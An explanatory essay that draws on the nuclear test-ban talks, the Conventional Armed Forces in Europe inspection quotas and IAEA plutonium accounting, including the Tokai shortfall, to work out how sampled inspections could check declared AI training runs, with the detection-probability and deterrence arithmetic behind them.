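# Arms-control precedents for checking declared AI training runs by sampled inspection

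## What it means to check a declaration by sampling

Many arms-control agreements rely on declarations, in which a party states what it holds or does, such as how many missiles are at a base or how much plutonium is in a store. The other parties, or an international agency acting for them, then check a sample of the declared items. They rarely check everything, partly because of the cost and partly because the host will not allow it. Inspectors have checked civil nuclear material in roughly this way since the early 1960s, and they later began checking missiles and chemical plants. Some researchers now propose using the same method to check the training of large AI models.

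In a training run, a developer produces such a model by passing data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does its task well. Training the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers call the total amount of calculation "compute". Many proposals write their rules in terms of compute because it is a rough guide to how capable a model may become.

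*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree not to carry out any training run above a fixed amount of compute without declaring it in advance and submitting it to monitoring. Daley assumes that each government wants warning of what the other is building; an inspection scheme cannot create that shared interest where it is missing. Even so, neither will let the other watch everything. To establish how large a run was, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre holds, how they connect, how busy they are and what they were computing. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national-security work.

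One way to check a declared run is to repeat part of it. The operator reports enough detail for a data centre that both sides trust to rerun some of the work and compare the results. This requires access to the developer's code, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such information could in some futures be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Sampling limits the exposure because the verifier (the party that checks) opens only a fraction of the records. The prover (the party that must show compliance) cannot know beforehand which records will be opened.

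### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is incorrect if something in it is false, such as a training run reported at half its real size. It is incomplete if it omits something it should include, such as a second model trained in an undeclared data centre. Sampling the declared records tests whether they are correct, but gives no direct evidence that the declaration is complete. A verifier could check every declared record, find them all true, and still not know about the undeclared data centre.

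The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 exposed a gap in nuclear inspections, which had focused mainly on declared material in declared facilities (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that these inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each of the weapons programmes behind them was discovered or ended before it had produced a weapon.

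Work on AI makes the same division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of large-scale compute from showing that there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones, which calls for other evidence, such as power measurements, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Sampling can support that task in one way. If the verifier knows how much computing a data centre could have done, and the declared runs prove genuine, the verifier has reason to ask about any capacity those runs don't explain.

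### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

Treaties also distinguish inspections by what triggers them. A routine inspection takes place at a declared site and requires no suspicion of a breach. Treaties often limit these inspections with a quota, the maximum number that a party may carry out, or must accept, in a given period. Within the quota, the inspectors may choose the site themselves or pick it at random. In a challenge inspection, one party suspects that another has broken the rules and demands to see a particular place, whether or not it was declared.

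Weapons treaties have mostly kept inspections of declared sites separate from inspections of suspected undeclared ones. Mayhew and colleagues' survey of the American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia lists short-notice visits to declared facilities, where inspectors compared the weapons present with the data the parties had exchanged. It lists separately the challenge or "suspect-site" inspections at places where no such weapons should be. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both kinds, and for managed access, which lets a host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors determine whether it is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, makes a similar distinction. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines routine inspections, some of them on randomly chosen dates, and "special" inspections, which the agency may conduct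 when a state's information and explanations are not adequate.

The separation between routine and challenge inspections is not perfect, since a party that can choose any declared site can use a routine visit to inspect the one it distrusts. But the separation is useful in practice, because a government can receive routine inspectors year after year without facing the accusation inherent in a challenge inspection.

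In the AI proposals, "challenge" usually has a different meaning, taken from cryptography, where the verifier picks a record at random and the prover has to open it. In treaty terms that is a routine inspection, and "audit request" is a clearer name for it. The odds that a random audit request succeeds can be worked out by simple counting, while the odds for a challenge inspection depend on how good the intelligence behind it was.

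### The chance of finding a false record

Suppose a party declares N items, of which k are false, and the verifier inspects n of them at random. Any particular false item has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out. The verifier finds nothing only if all k false items stay out, and the chance of that is roughly 1 − n/N multiplied by itself k times. The detection probability, the chance that the sample contains at least one false item, is therefore about

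1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If ten of 1,000 declared records are false, a verifier who inspects 100 at random has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of picking at least one false record. A 95 per cent chance requires about 259 inspections.

The formula is an approximation because the verifier does not inspect the same record twice. Each false record that escapes inspection makes the next one slightly less likely to escape. The exact chance that all ten escape 100 inspections is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998, continuing for ten terms. Using it raises the detection probability by a fifth of a percentage point and lowers the required sample from 259 records to 258. The IAEA uses the same approximation to set its sample sizes, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to its inspections.

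The result depends heavily on how many false items the cheating requires. For a list of 1,000:

| False records | Chance that 100 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 2 | 19% | 777 |
| 10 | 65% | 259 |
| 50 | more than 99% | 59 |

Sampling therefore works well against cheating that leaves traces in many places, but badly against a single false entry. In AI, one large undisclosed training run might be the whole violation. If the items on the list are entire runs, the top row of the table applies, and the verifier has to inspect nearly all of them. If each run consists of many smaller records, and lying about the run forces the developer to falsify dozens of them, sampling is much more likely to catch the lie. Much of the design work on AI verification is an attempt to increase k, the number of false records.

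The sample also has to grow with the length of the list, because a verifier usually worries about a fixed amount of cheating. An opinion pollster, who is estimating a share, can use about the same sample for a city as for a country. If ten of 10,000 records are false, a verifier needs about 2,589 inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A party with something to hide could exploit this by padding its declaration with trivial but true entries, unless the rules define what counts as an item or let the number of inspections rise with the total.

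All of this assumes that the draw is random and that the prover has fixed its declaration before learning which records were drawn. A prover that could see the draw first would correct the records the verifier was about to open.

### False records that pass inspection

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector who opens a false record always recognises it. The IAEA separates the two steps that detection requires. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes a false item, and the identification probability is the chance that the inspector's measurement then shows it to be false. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to search satellites for hidden nuclear warheads, includes the identification probability κ in the formula. For small samples, the chance of detection becomes about 1 − (1 − κn/N)^k.

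If inspectors recognise only half of the false records they inspect, checking 100 of the 1,000 records gives them about a 40 per cent chance of finding a false one, down from 65 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 518 inspections, twice as many as before. Better measurement can therefore reduce the number of inspections needed, which may suit a host that objects more to the number of visits than to the instruments.

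The adjusted formula still overstates the verifier's chance of detection, because it assumes that each failure to recognise a false record is independent of the others. Someone who has found a way to forge training records that survive re-execution will use it on all ten. κ is then close to zero for every false record, and no quota is large enough to compensate.

Inspectors can also flag honest records by mistake. If each inspection of an honest record has a one in a hundred chance of a false alarm, 259 inspections of an entirely honest declaration will produce at least one about 93 per cent of the time. A sampling scheme therefore needs an agreed way to follow up a suspicious result before anyone treats it as a breach.

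### When detection deters

A verifier would rather prevent cheating than discover it. Whether a given detection probability is enough for that depends on what the cheater stands to win and lose. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition. Count honest behaviour as zero. A state that cheats and escapes detection gains d, and one that cheats and gets caught loses b. If p is the detection probability, cheating does not pay when

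p × b > (1 − p) × d

which is the same as p > d/(b + d). If the loss equals the gain, the verifier needs a detection probability above 50 per cent. If the loss is twice the gain, anything above a third will do. If the gain is nine times the loss, the figure is 90 per cent. In the example with ten false records among 1,000, and inspectors who always recognise them, those thresholds correspond to about 67, 40 and 206 inspections. Heavier penalties can stand in for more inspections, provided that the other side believes in them.

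The penalty b is a net loss, after subtracting whatever the cheater keeps. If a nuclear inspector recovers the missing material, the cheater may keep little. A trained AI model is easy to copy, so a state caught after the run has ended may still have it. If the cheater keeps the whole gain, cheating leaves it worse off on average only when p times the penalty exceeds d. A penalty twice the size of the gain then requires a detection probability above 50 per cent, compared with a third if the cheater keeps nothing. A penalty smaller than the gain does not deter cheating even if detection is certain. Daley argues that a regime that finds a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. He wants checks during training and consequences agreed beforehand.

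False alarms weaken deterrence because they burden honest states too. Avenhaus finds that when the game includes false alarms, steady compliance is no longer a stable outcome if the inspector is free to decide whether to inspect. An inspector who expects honesty would rather not inspect than deal with false alarms, and a state that expects no inspection will cheat. The problem disappears if the inspector announces a policy in advance and the state believes it. A treaty can make the announcement credible by binding the inspector to a fixed rate of random inspections, which is an argument for writing the rate into the agreement.

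The condition is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating a quota, because nobody can measure d and b for a government. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that it should rise with the agency's ability to detect. The value of p also has to cover every way of cheating. If a state faces a 95 per cent chance of detection for falsifying a declared run and a 5 per cent chance for training in a hidden data centre, it will choose the hidden data centre.

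The required p can also rise while an agreement is in force, so a sampling rate that deters at signature may be too low two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that secretly broke out at the start would catch up in 12 months, but one that did so two years later would need only 5.74 months. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to respond and deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come at 31.8 months; if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of either country, but the direction of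 the effect does not depend on the exact figures.

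## The number of inspections in the test-ban talks and the conventional forces treaty

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on a ban on nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air or under the sea from outside the other's borders, but a small underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish the two. Some tremors each year would therefore remain unexplained from a distance. Inspectors could visit the sites of a few of them, and the governments spent years arguing about how many.

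### Three inspections or seven

In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year in answer to an American suggestion of 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Relations were poor because the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory in May, which caused a summit in Paris to collapse. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West wanted inspections only to send "NATO spies" into the country. By early 1963 it was again talking of two or three. The Americans had meanwhile lowered their number to 10 and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that March.

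The Americans argued that they needed seven inspections because the Soviets could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT), and fewer visits would not rule such tests out. The Crimson replied that seismology had improved so much that the demand no longer looked justified. Better instruments reduce the need for inspections because they leave fewer tremors unexplained. In a hypothetical year with 100 unexplained tremors, 20 inspections would cover a fifth of them. If better seismographs left only 35 unexplained, seven inspections would cover the same share, and if they left 15, three would be enough. This shows how the Americans could have cut their demand from 20 to seven without accepting any more risk.

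The same arithmetic shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that 35 tremors are unexplained and one of them is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 9 per cent chance of reaching it and seven have a 20 per cent chance, so neither number offered much protection against a single test. If five of the tremors are secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one are about 38 and 70 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by choosing the tremors that looked most like explosions, but they might also have reached the right place and found nothing.

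None of this produces a correct number, and Daley argues that neither government had one. He sees three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty each side would accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's argument, in her history of nuclear verification, that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions but does not determine what counts as adequate. One dispute concerned "cavity decoupling", a real method of muffling an explosion by setting it off inside a very large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the method would be easy to use and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs.

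The history of the offers supports Gallagher's view. Instruments improved between 1960 and 1963, yet the number of inspections the Soviets offered went from three to none and back to two or three, which fits changes in relations better than advances in seismology. The American figure was not a settled technical finding either, since officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed over how many inspections it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's history of the period. Technical facts still set limits, since nobody demanded inspections to detect tests in the atmosphere.

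Each leader also had opponents at home. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, describes both him and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as held back by factions that resisted any compromise. Confusion about the American position may have made matters worse. In the spring of 1963, the State Department told American diplomats in Moscow to say, if the question came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

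Britain and the United States reportedly offered at least one compromise. In April 1963 a newspaper story, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited unnamed sources as saying that the two countries had proposed a total number of inspections for a seven-year period. The total was believed to be 30, or just over four a year. Pooling the inspections would also have let the inspecting side save them for a year with suspicious activity, but no agreement followed.

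### Leaving underground tests out

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspections, and he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Harriman saw "no use arguing". He and Hailsham said that their governments would still prefer a comprehensive ban, but would accept, as a first step, a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could monitor these environments with its own intelligence and sensors, which arms-control treaties call "national technical means".

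ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats, recounts that the Western governments had long maintained that a test ban without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later agreements. A ban limited to the three environments was consistent with that principle, because it covered only what they could check from outside. The three governments signed it 21 days after the Moscow talks opened. They had ended the argument over inspections by leaving out underground tests, the only ones that required inspections, and they continued to conduct those tests.

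The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits underground tests and sets no annual quota of inspections. A state that suspects a test can request an inspection, which goes ahead only if enough members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that convention's own council votes to stop it. Requiring a vote to approve each inspection means governments don't have to agree years in advance on how many suspicious events there will be. It also protects the host from frivolous requests, since the accuser has to persuade other states.

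In return, the accusing state gives up the certainty of getting an inspection. With a quota of seven, the United States could have sent inspectors to seven sites whatever other governments thought. Under the 1996 rule, whether it gets an inspection depends on the council's politics, so nobody can calculate a detection probability from the treaty's text. The treaty has not entered into force, so states have not been able to see how the council would act.

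### A quota based on declared units

In November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the weapons each bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, gives the ceilings for each side as 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Luxembourg would declare two inspectable units and the Soviet Union 910, so the negotiators needed a formula for the number of inspections instead of one number for every country.

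In the talks on the conventional forces treaty, NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed over how to set each country's inspection quota. NATO wanted to base it on the country's area and the number of weapons there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to count military units, storage sites and training camps. In a study written soon after the signing, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes this as one of the main verification disputes of the talks. Independent estimates suggested that NATO's formula would lead to about 800 inspections a year at Eastern sites and 350 at Western ones. NATO objected that the Warsaw Pact's formula would distort the quotas, since some states spread small arsenals over many sites and others kept large arsenals at a few.

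The parties settled on a number of inspections equal to a percentage of the "objects of verification" that each state declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, which reproduces the treaty's inspection rules, defines these mainly as brigades, regiments, air wings and separately located battalions that hold weapons limited by the treaty. Storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields can also qualify. Inspections are counted by unit rather than by base, so inspectors who want to examine two regiments at the same base must use two inspections.

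The Soviet delegation said that its experts considered coverage of 7 to 8 per cent sufficient, but it offered more to meet NATO's concerns. The final percentages matched or exceeded that offer:

| Period | Soviet offer | Agreed quota, as a share of declared units | Share of the quota usable for challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 10% | 15% |
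| The following 120 days | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Each later year | 10% | 15% | 23% |

The quota was highest when inspectors had the most to confirm, first the opening declarations and later the new, lower holdings. It was lowest during the three years of reductions because inspectors could also watch states destroy or convert their weapons, and those visits did not count towards the quota.

Challenge inspections covered areas of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. They counted toward the same total as other inspections, so each one left the inspecting state with one fewer for declared units. A host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*,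 which explains the rules from the American side, says that a state that consistently refused could be accused of bad faith. It also notes that inspecting states could redirect any unused challenge inspections to declared sites, so a refusal did not reduce the total number of visits.

### Romania's quota

Romania declared 127 objects of verification in February 1991. Its quota for the first 120 days was 20 per cent of that, or 25.4. The protocol has no rule for rounding, but the American analysis favours rounding down, because the number of inspections may not exceed the quota. On that reading, and with an unchanged declaration, Romania had to accept 25 inspections in the first 120 days, up to three of them challenge inspections. In each of the next three years it had to accept 12, up to one of them a challenge inspection. The second 120-day period again allowed 25 inspections, including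 up to three challenge inspections, and each later year allowed 19, including up to four.

Further rules prevented any one country from dominating the inspections. No state could use more than half of Romania's quota in a calendar year, and no ally of Romania could carry out more than five inspections there.

In a later year, if all 19 inspections went to randomly chosen units and 13 of the 127 units held more weapons than Romania had declared, inspectors would have an 89 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 13. If a single unit held all the excess, the chance would fall to 15 per cent. SIPRI thought the lower chance of detection mattered little for tanks and artillery. To hide a force 10 per cent above the limit in only 1 per cent of its units, a bloc would have to give each of those units about ten times its permitted equipment, and SIPRI expected satellites or other intelligence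 to detect this.

A more serious weakness was that each state's own declaration determined how many inspections it received. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union declared a third fewer units than its senior representatives had disclosed during the talks, according to a history of the American inspection agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. It had moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, which was legal before signature. It had also reassigned some army units to the naval infantry and coastal defence, and claimed that the treaty did not cover them. The smaller declaration cut NATO's inspection quota, and the dispute took seven months of negotiation to settle.

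A percentage quota keeps the same proportion of declared units open to inspection, however short the list is. But if a state leaves a third of its units off the list, it also cuts by a third the number of challenge inspections that other states can use to look for them. The treaty guaranteed at least one challenge inspection a year, subject to the right of refusal. Above that minimum, the number of inspections available for finding undeclared weapons depended on the state's own declaration, which inspectors had reason to doubt.

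### The inspection record

The Soviet Union had broken up by the time inspections began. The Federation of American Scientists records that American teams carried out 44 inspections in nine countries during the first 120 days. Only one, in Belarus, was a challenge inspection. American planners had expected between 60 and 150 inspections, but the Soviet declaration was shorter than they had assumed, and most other NATO members wanted to use their own inspection rights. NATO's coordinating committee gave the United States 18 per cent of the alliance's share.

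Agreeing on the number of inspections did not settle what inspectors could see. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*, access within declared sites became the most contentious issue for American teams in this first period. The United States understood that a team inspecting one unit could go anywhere on the base except areas used only by another unit.

Under the conventional forces treaty, escorts could keep inspectors out of any entrance less than two metres wide, since no tank or other weapon limited by the treaty could fit through it. They could also cover sensitive equipment. If they turned inspectors away from a hardened aircraft shelter, the inspectors could demand that the escorts bring out any limited weapons inside for counting.

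Russia hosted roughly 50 inspections a year until it suspended its participation in the treaty on 12 December 2007. The treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension, yet Russia stopped providing data and accepting inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* traces the dispute to Russia's demands for changes to the force limits and ratification of an updated treaty, not to inspections. NATO members would not ratify the updated treaty until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Boese's *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* reported that Russia was turning inspectors away in 2008.

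The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* suggests that Moscow may have suspended the treaty mainly to stop the inspections. Russia invaded Georgia less than nine months after the suspension, and inspectors might have noticed the preparations. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not prove it, and Russia's stated complaints were years old.

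NATO members at first continued to meet their own obligations, but later began to stop meeting those they owed Russia. The Netherlands, for example, ended its data exchanges with Russia and refused Russian inspections from November 2011, according to the entry *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023. The quota formula had remained in use after one of the two blocs it was written for broke up, but it could not keep Russia in the treaty once Russia no longer wanted the limits.

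### Why the percentage was easier to agree

The conventional forces negotiators agreed on a percentage quota, while the test-ban negotiators failed to agree on a fixed number of inspections. One reason is that the percentage quota gave negotiators more to trade. In the test-ban talks, any move between three and seven inspections was plainly a concession by one side. In 1990 the parties could bargain over what to count, the percentage in each of four periods and the share for challenge inspections. NATO accepted something close to the Eastern way of counting, and the Soviet Union accepted higher percentages than it had offered. Every country then followed the same rule, so no government had to explain why it had agreed to a special number for its own territory.

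The political climate was also much better in 1990, and SIPRI gives growing trust as one reason the parties settled for less inspection than some had proposed. Western governments had begun to consider how inspections would affect their own sites. The United States had wanted permanent inspectors at hundreds of weapons factories in both alliances, but dropped the idea in January 1990 under pressure from its allies.

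The larger difference was in what the inspectors were looking for and where they would have to go. A single secret explosion would have broken a test ban. In the conventional talks, according to SIPRI, Western experts were coming to think that a violation would matter militarily once it exceeded the limits by 20 to 30 per cent. Cheating on that scale would probably involve many units, and a modest sample works well for detecting violations that widespread.

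Inspectors checking a test ban would also have had to visit undeclared places, wherever a tremor raised suspicion of a test. The 1990 treaty called such visits challenge inspections, and its parties agreed on a number for them only by letting the host refuse. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, did set a fixed annual quota, but for inspections at declared bases. So a fixed number was not the main obstacle in 1963. The Soviet Union was being asked to accept inspections on suspicion with no right to refuse them, which no party to the 1990 treaty had to do.

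## IAEA accounting for declared nuclear material

The IAEA works more like an auditor than like the inspectors under the conventional forces treaty, who could count tanks. It examines the accounts of nuclear material and measures a sample of what they list, because much of the material is liquid or powder and changes form as it moves through a plant.

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks on all their civil nuclear material. Their agreements with the agency follow its 1972 model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). The stated aim of the checks is "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of material to weapons or unknown purposes.

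### The state's accounts

A state first divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas. In each area, such as a reactor or one part of a processing plant, the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. The state sends the agency an opening inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports each month's additions and removals within 30 days of the end of that month.

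The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year, by measuring or estimating all the material in the area. The state has 30 days to report the result, with a list of every batch. IAEA inspectors come during the inventory or soon after it. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure some of the listed items. They also send samples to the agency's laboratory. Between visits, seals and surveillance devices help show whether anyone has moved the material.

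Each stocktaking allows the operator and the agency to calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, the recorded balance is 90 kg. If the measured stock is 89.5 kg, 0.5 kg is unaccounted for. Comparing a data centre's capacity with its declared training runs would involve a similar subtraction.

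In a store of separate, sealed items, the result should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or a missing item. At a plant that processes loose material, the result is rarely zero and can be negative (an apparent gain of material), because every measurement has some error and some material stays in pipes, filters and equipment, where the operator can only estimate it.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a measurement problem at a small plant in Karlsruhe, West Germany, that dissolved spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Some particles of fuel did not dissolve, and the IAEA found that the operator was filtering them out of its samples before analysis. Any plutonium in those particles therefore went unmeasured and ended up in the waste, adding to the material unaccounted for.

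Nuclear material can cause a dispute even when its location is known. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reported that more plutonium had stuck in a Japanese plant's production line than the operator expected. An American campaign group called the plutonium "presently unaccounted for". Japanese officials replied that they knew where it was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the amount during a routine monthly visit.

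### How much material, and how soon

The agency uses the significant quantity to decide how large a discrepancy matters. This is the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not estimates of the minimum a bomb needs.

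The agency also has to find a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. The IAEA's glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming that it had already built and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, or fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
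| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

The agency's traditional timeliness goals followed roughly from these estimates. They were one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Annual stocktaking is too infrequent to meet a one-month goal, so inspectors make interim checks at plants that hold separated plutonium.

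### What a discrepancy proves

For each type of plant, the agency publishes the measurement uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a material balance, expressed as a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results scatter). The figure is 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant and 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

One per cent of a large amount of plutonium can exceed a significant quantity. Suppose that the agency investigates only results so high that an honest plant would produce them 1 per cent of the time, which is a typical setting. With normally distributed errors, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations. The chance that the loss of 8 kg takes the result over that threshold falls quickly as the plant gets larger:

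| Plutonium in the balance | Standard deviation | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% |
| 300 kg | 3 kg | 63% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 37% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% |

Even at the Karlsruhe plant, which produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, an annual balance of this accuracy would miss more than a third of such losses. The agency could lower the alarm threshold, but it would then accuse honest operators more often. Accepting a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the chance of detection at the 800 kg plant only from 9 to 26 per cent.

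Closing the balance more often works well for detecting a sudden removal because each balance covers less material. Some large plants keep nearly continuous accounts for this reason. A state could still take a little in each period, so the agency also adds up the discrepancies over several periods and looks for a trend.

A state that removes plutonium can keep accurate records and hope the shortfall passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). If the state removes 8 kg from a book stock of 800 kg, the operator correctly reports finding 792 kg and blames the instruments. Alternatively, the operator can falsify the inventory and report all 800 kg. The operator's balance then comes to zero despite the loss, and inspectors will find the loss only if they measure the right containers themselves.

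### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was about 2.9 per cent of the expected total. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, said this was enough for 25 nuclear bombs, or about 8 kg per bomb.

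The expected total was an estimate. Engineers calculate the plutonium in a spent fuel rod from how the fuel was used in the reactor, rather than weighing it, and the science ministry said that this calculation was difficult. The 206 kg was the difference between the calculated amount and a measured one, so part of it may never have existed.

In April the government cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the breakdown:

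| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Mixed with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Lost through radioactive decay in storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 kg |

The decay is expected because plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years. The ministry attributed the original figure to a computational error and said the IAEA had endorsed the revision.

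According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, inspectors had worked at Tokai since 1977, but the IAEA and Japan did not agree on random sampling of the liquid waste tanks until 1996. In 1998 the agency told Japan that its results differed from the operator's declarations. The IAEA, Japan and the operator then improved the methods for measuring plutonium in the waste. In 2003 the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

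Independent sampling found a real error in the declarations, but only 21 years after the first inspections. If the 106 kg had gone to a weapons programme in the early 1980s, the discovery would have come far too late to meet the one-month goal.

The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8 per cent of the plutonium that the plant should have extracted. Whether it is suspicious depends on the kind of measurement error. If the yearly errors were random and had a standard deviation of 1 per cent, they would have largely cancelled out over 25 years, leaving a standard deviation of about 14 kg in the total. A shortfall of 59 kg would then be more than four standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. If every year's measurements had the same 1 per cent bias, the errors would have added up, and a shortfall of 71 kg would be unremarkable. Undissolved fuel and plutonium lost to waste tend to produce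 errors in one direction, which favours the innocent explanation. But the total alone does not show which explanation is right, and 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

The 106 kg in the waste is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the agency's 25 per cent figure for waste stores applied to Tokai, the standard deviation of that amount would be 26 kg, or three significant quantities. A dishonest operator could explain away a shortfall by overstating the amount in the waste, so an outside check on the tanks matters more than the waste's low value as bomb material would suggest.

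Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency's governing board can refer a case without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred. The board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state a chance to explain. When a shortfall is ambiguous, the decision therefore depends on the judgement of governments.

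### How many items to measure

To decide how many containers in a large store to measure, the agency runs the formula for detection probability in reverse. It sets the chance of missing a diversion that it will accept, β, and solves for the sample size, n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the store, and D is the number that the state must falsify to divert one significant quantity. In a store of 500 items that each contain 2 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty four to obtain one significant quantity, 8 kg, so D is 4. If the agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 218.8, so inspectors measure 219 items.

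The IAEA commonly uses three levels of detection probability: 90, 50 and 20 per cent. In this store, inspectors would have to check 219, 80 and 28 items respectively to reach those levels, so accepting a 50 per cent chance of detection instead of 90 per cent reduces the number of items to check by almost two-thirds.

The size of the containers also affects how many inspectors must check. If the same 1,000 kg were in 125 containers of 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 113 of them, or 90 per cent. If it were in 2,000 containers of 500 g, the state would need to empty 16, and inspectors would have to check only 269, or 13 per cent. Smaller containers let inspectors check a smaller share of the stock because there are more emptied containers to find, but inspectors have to open more containers in total.

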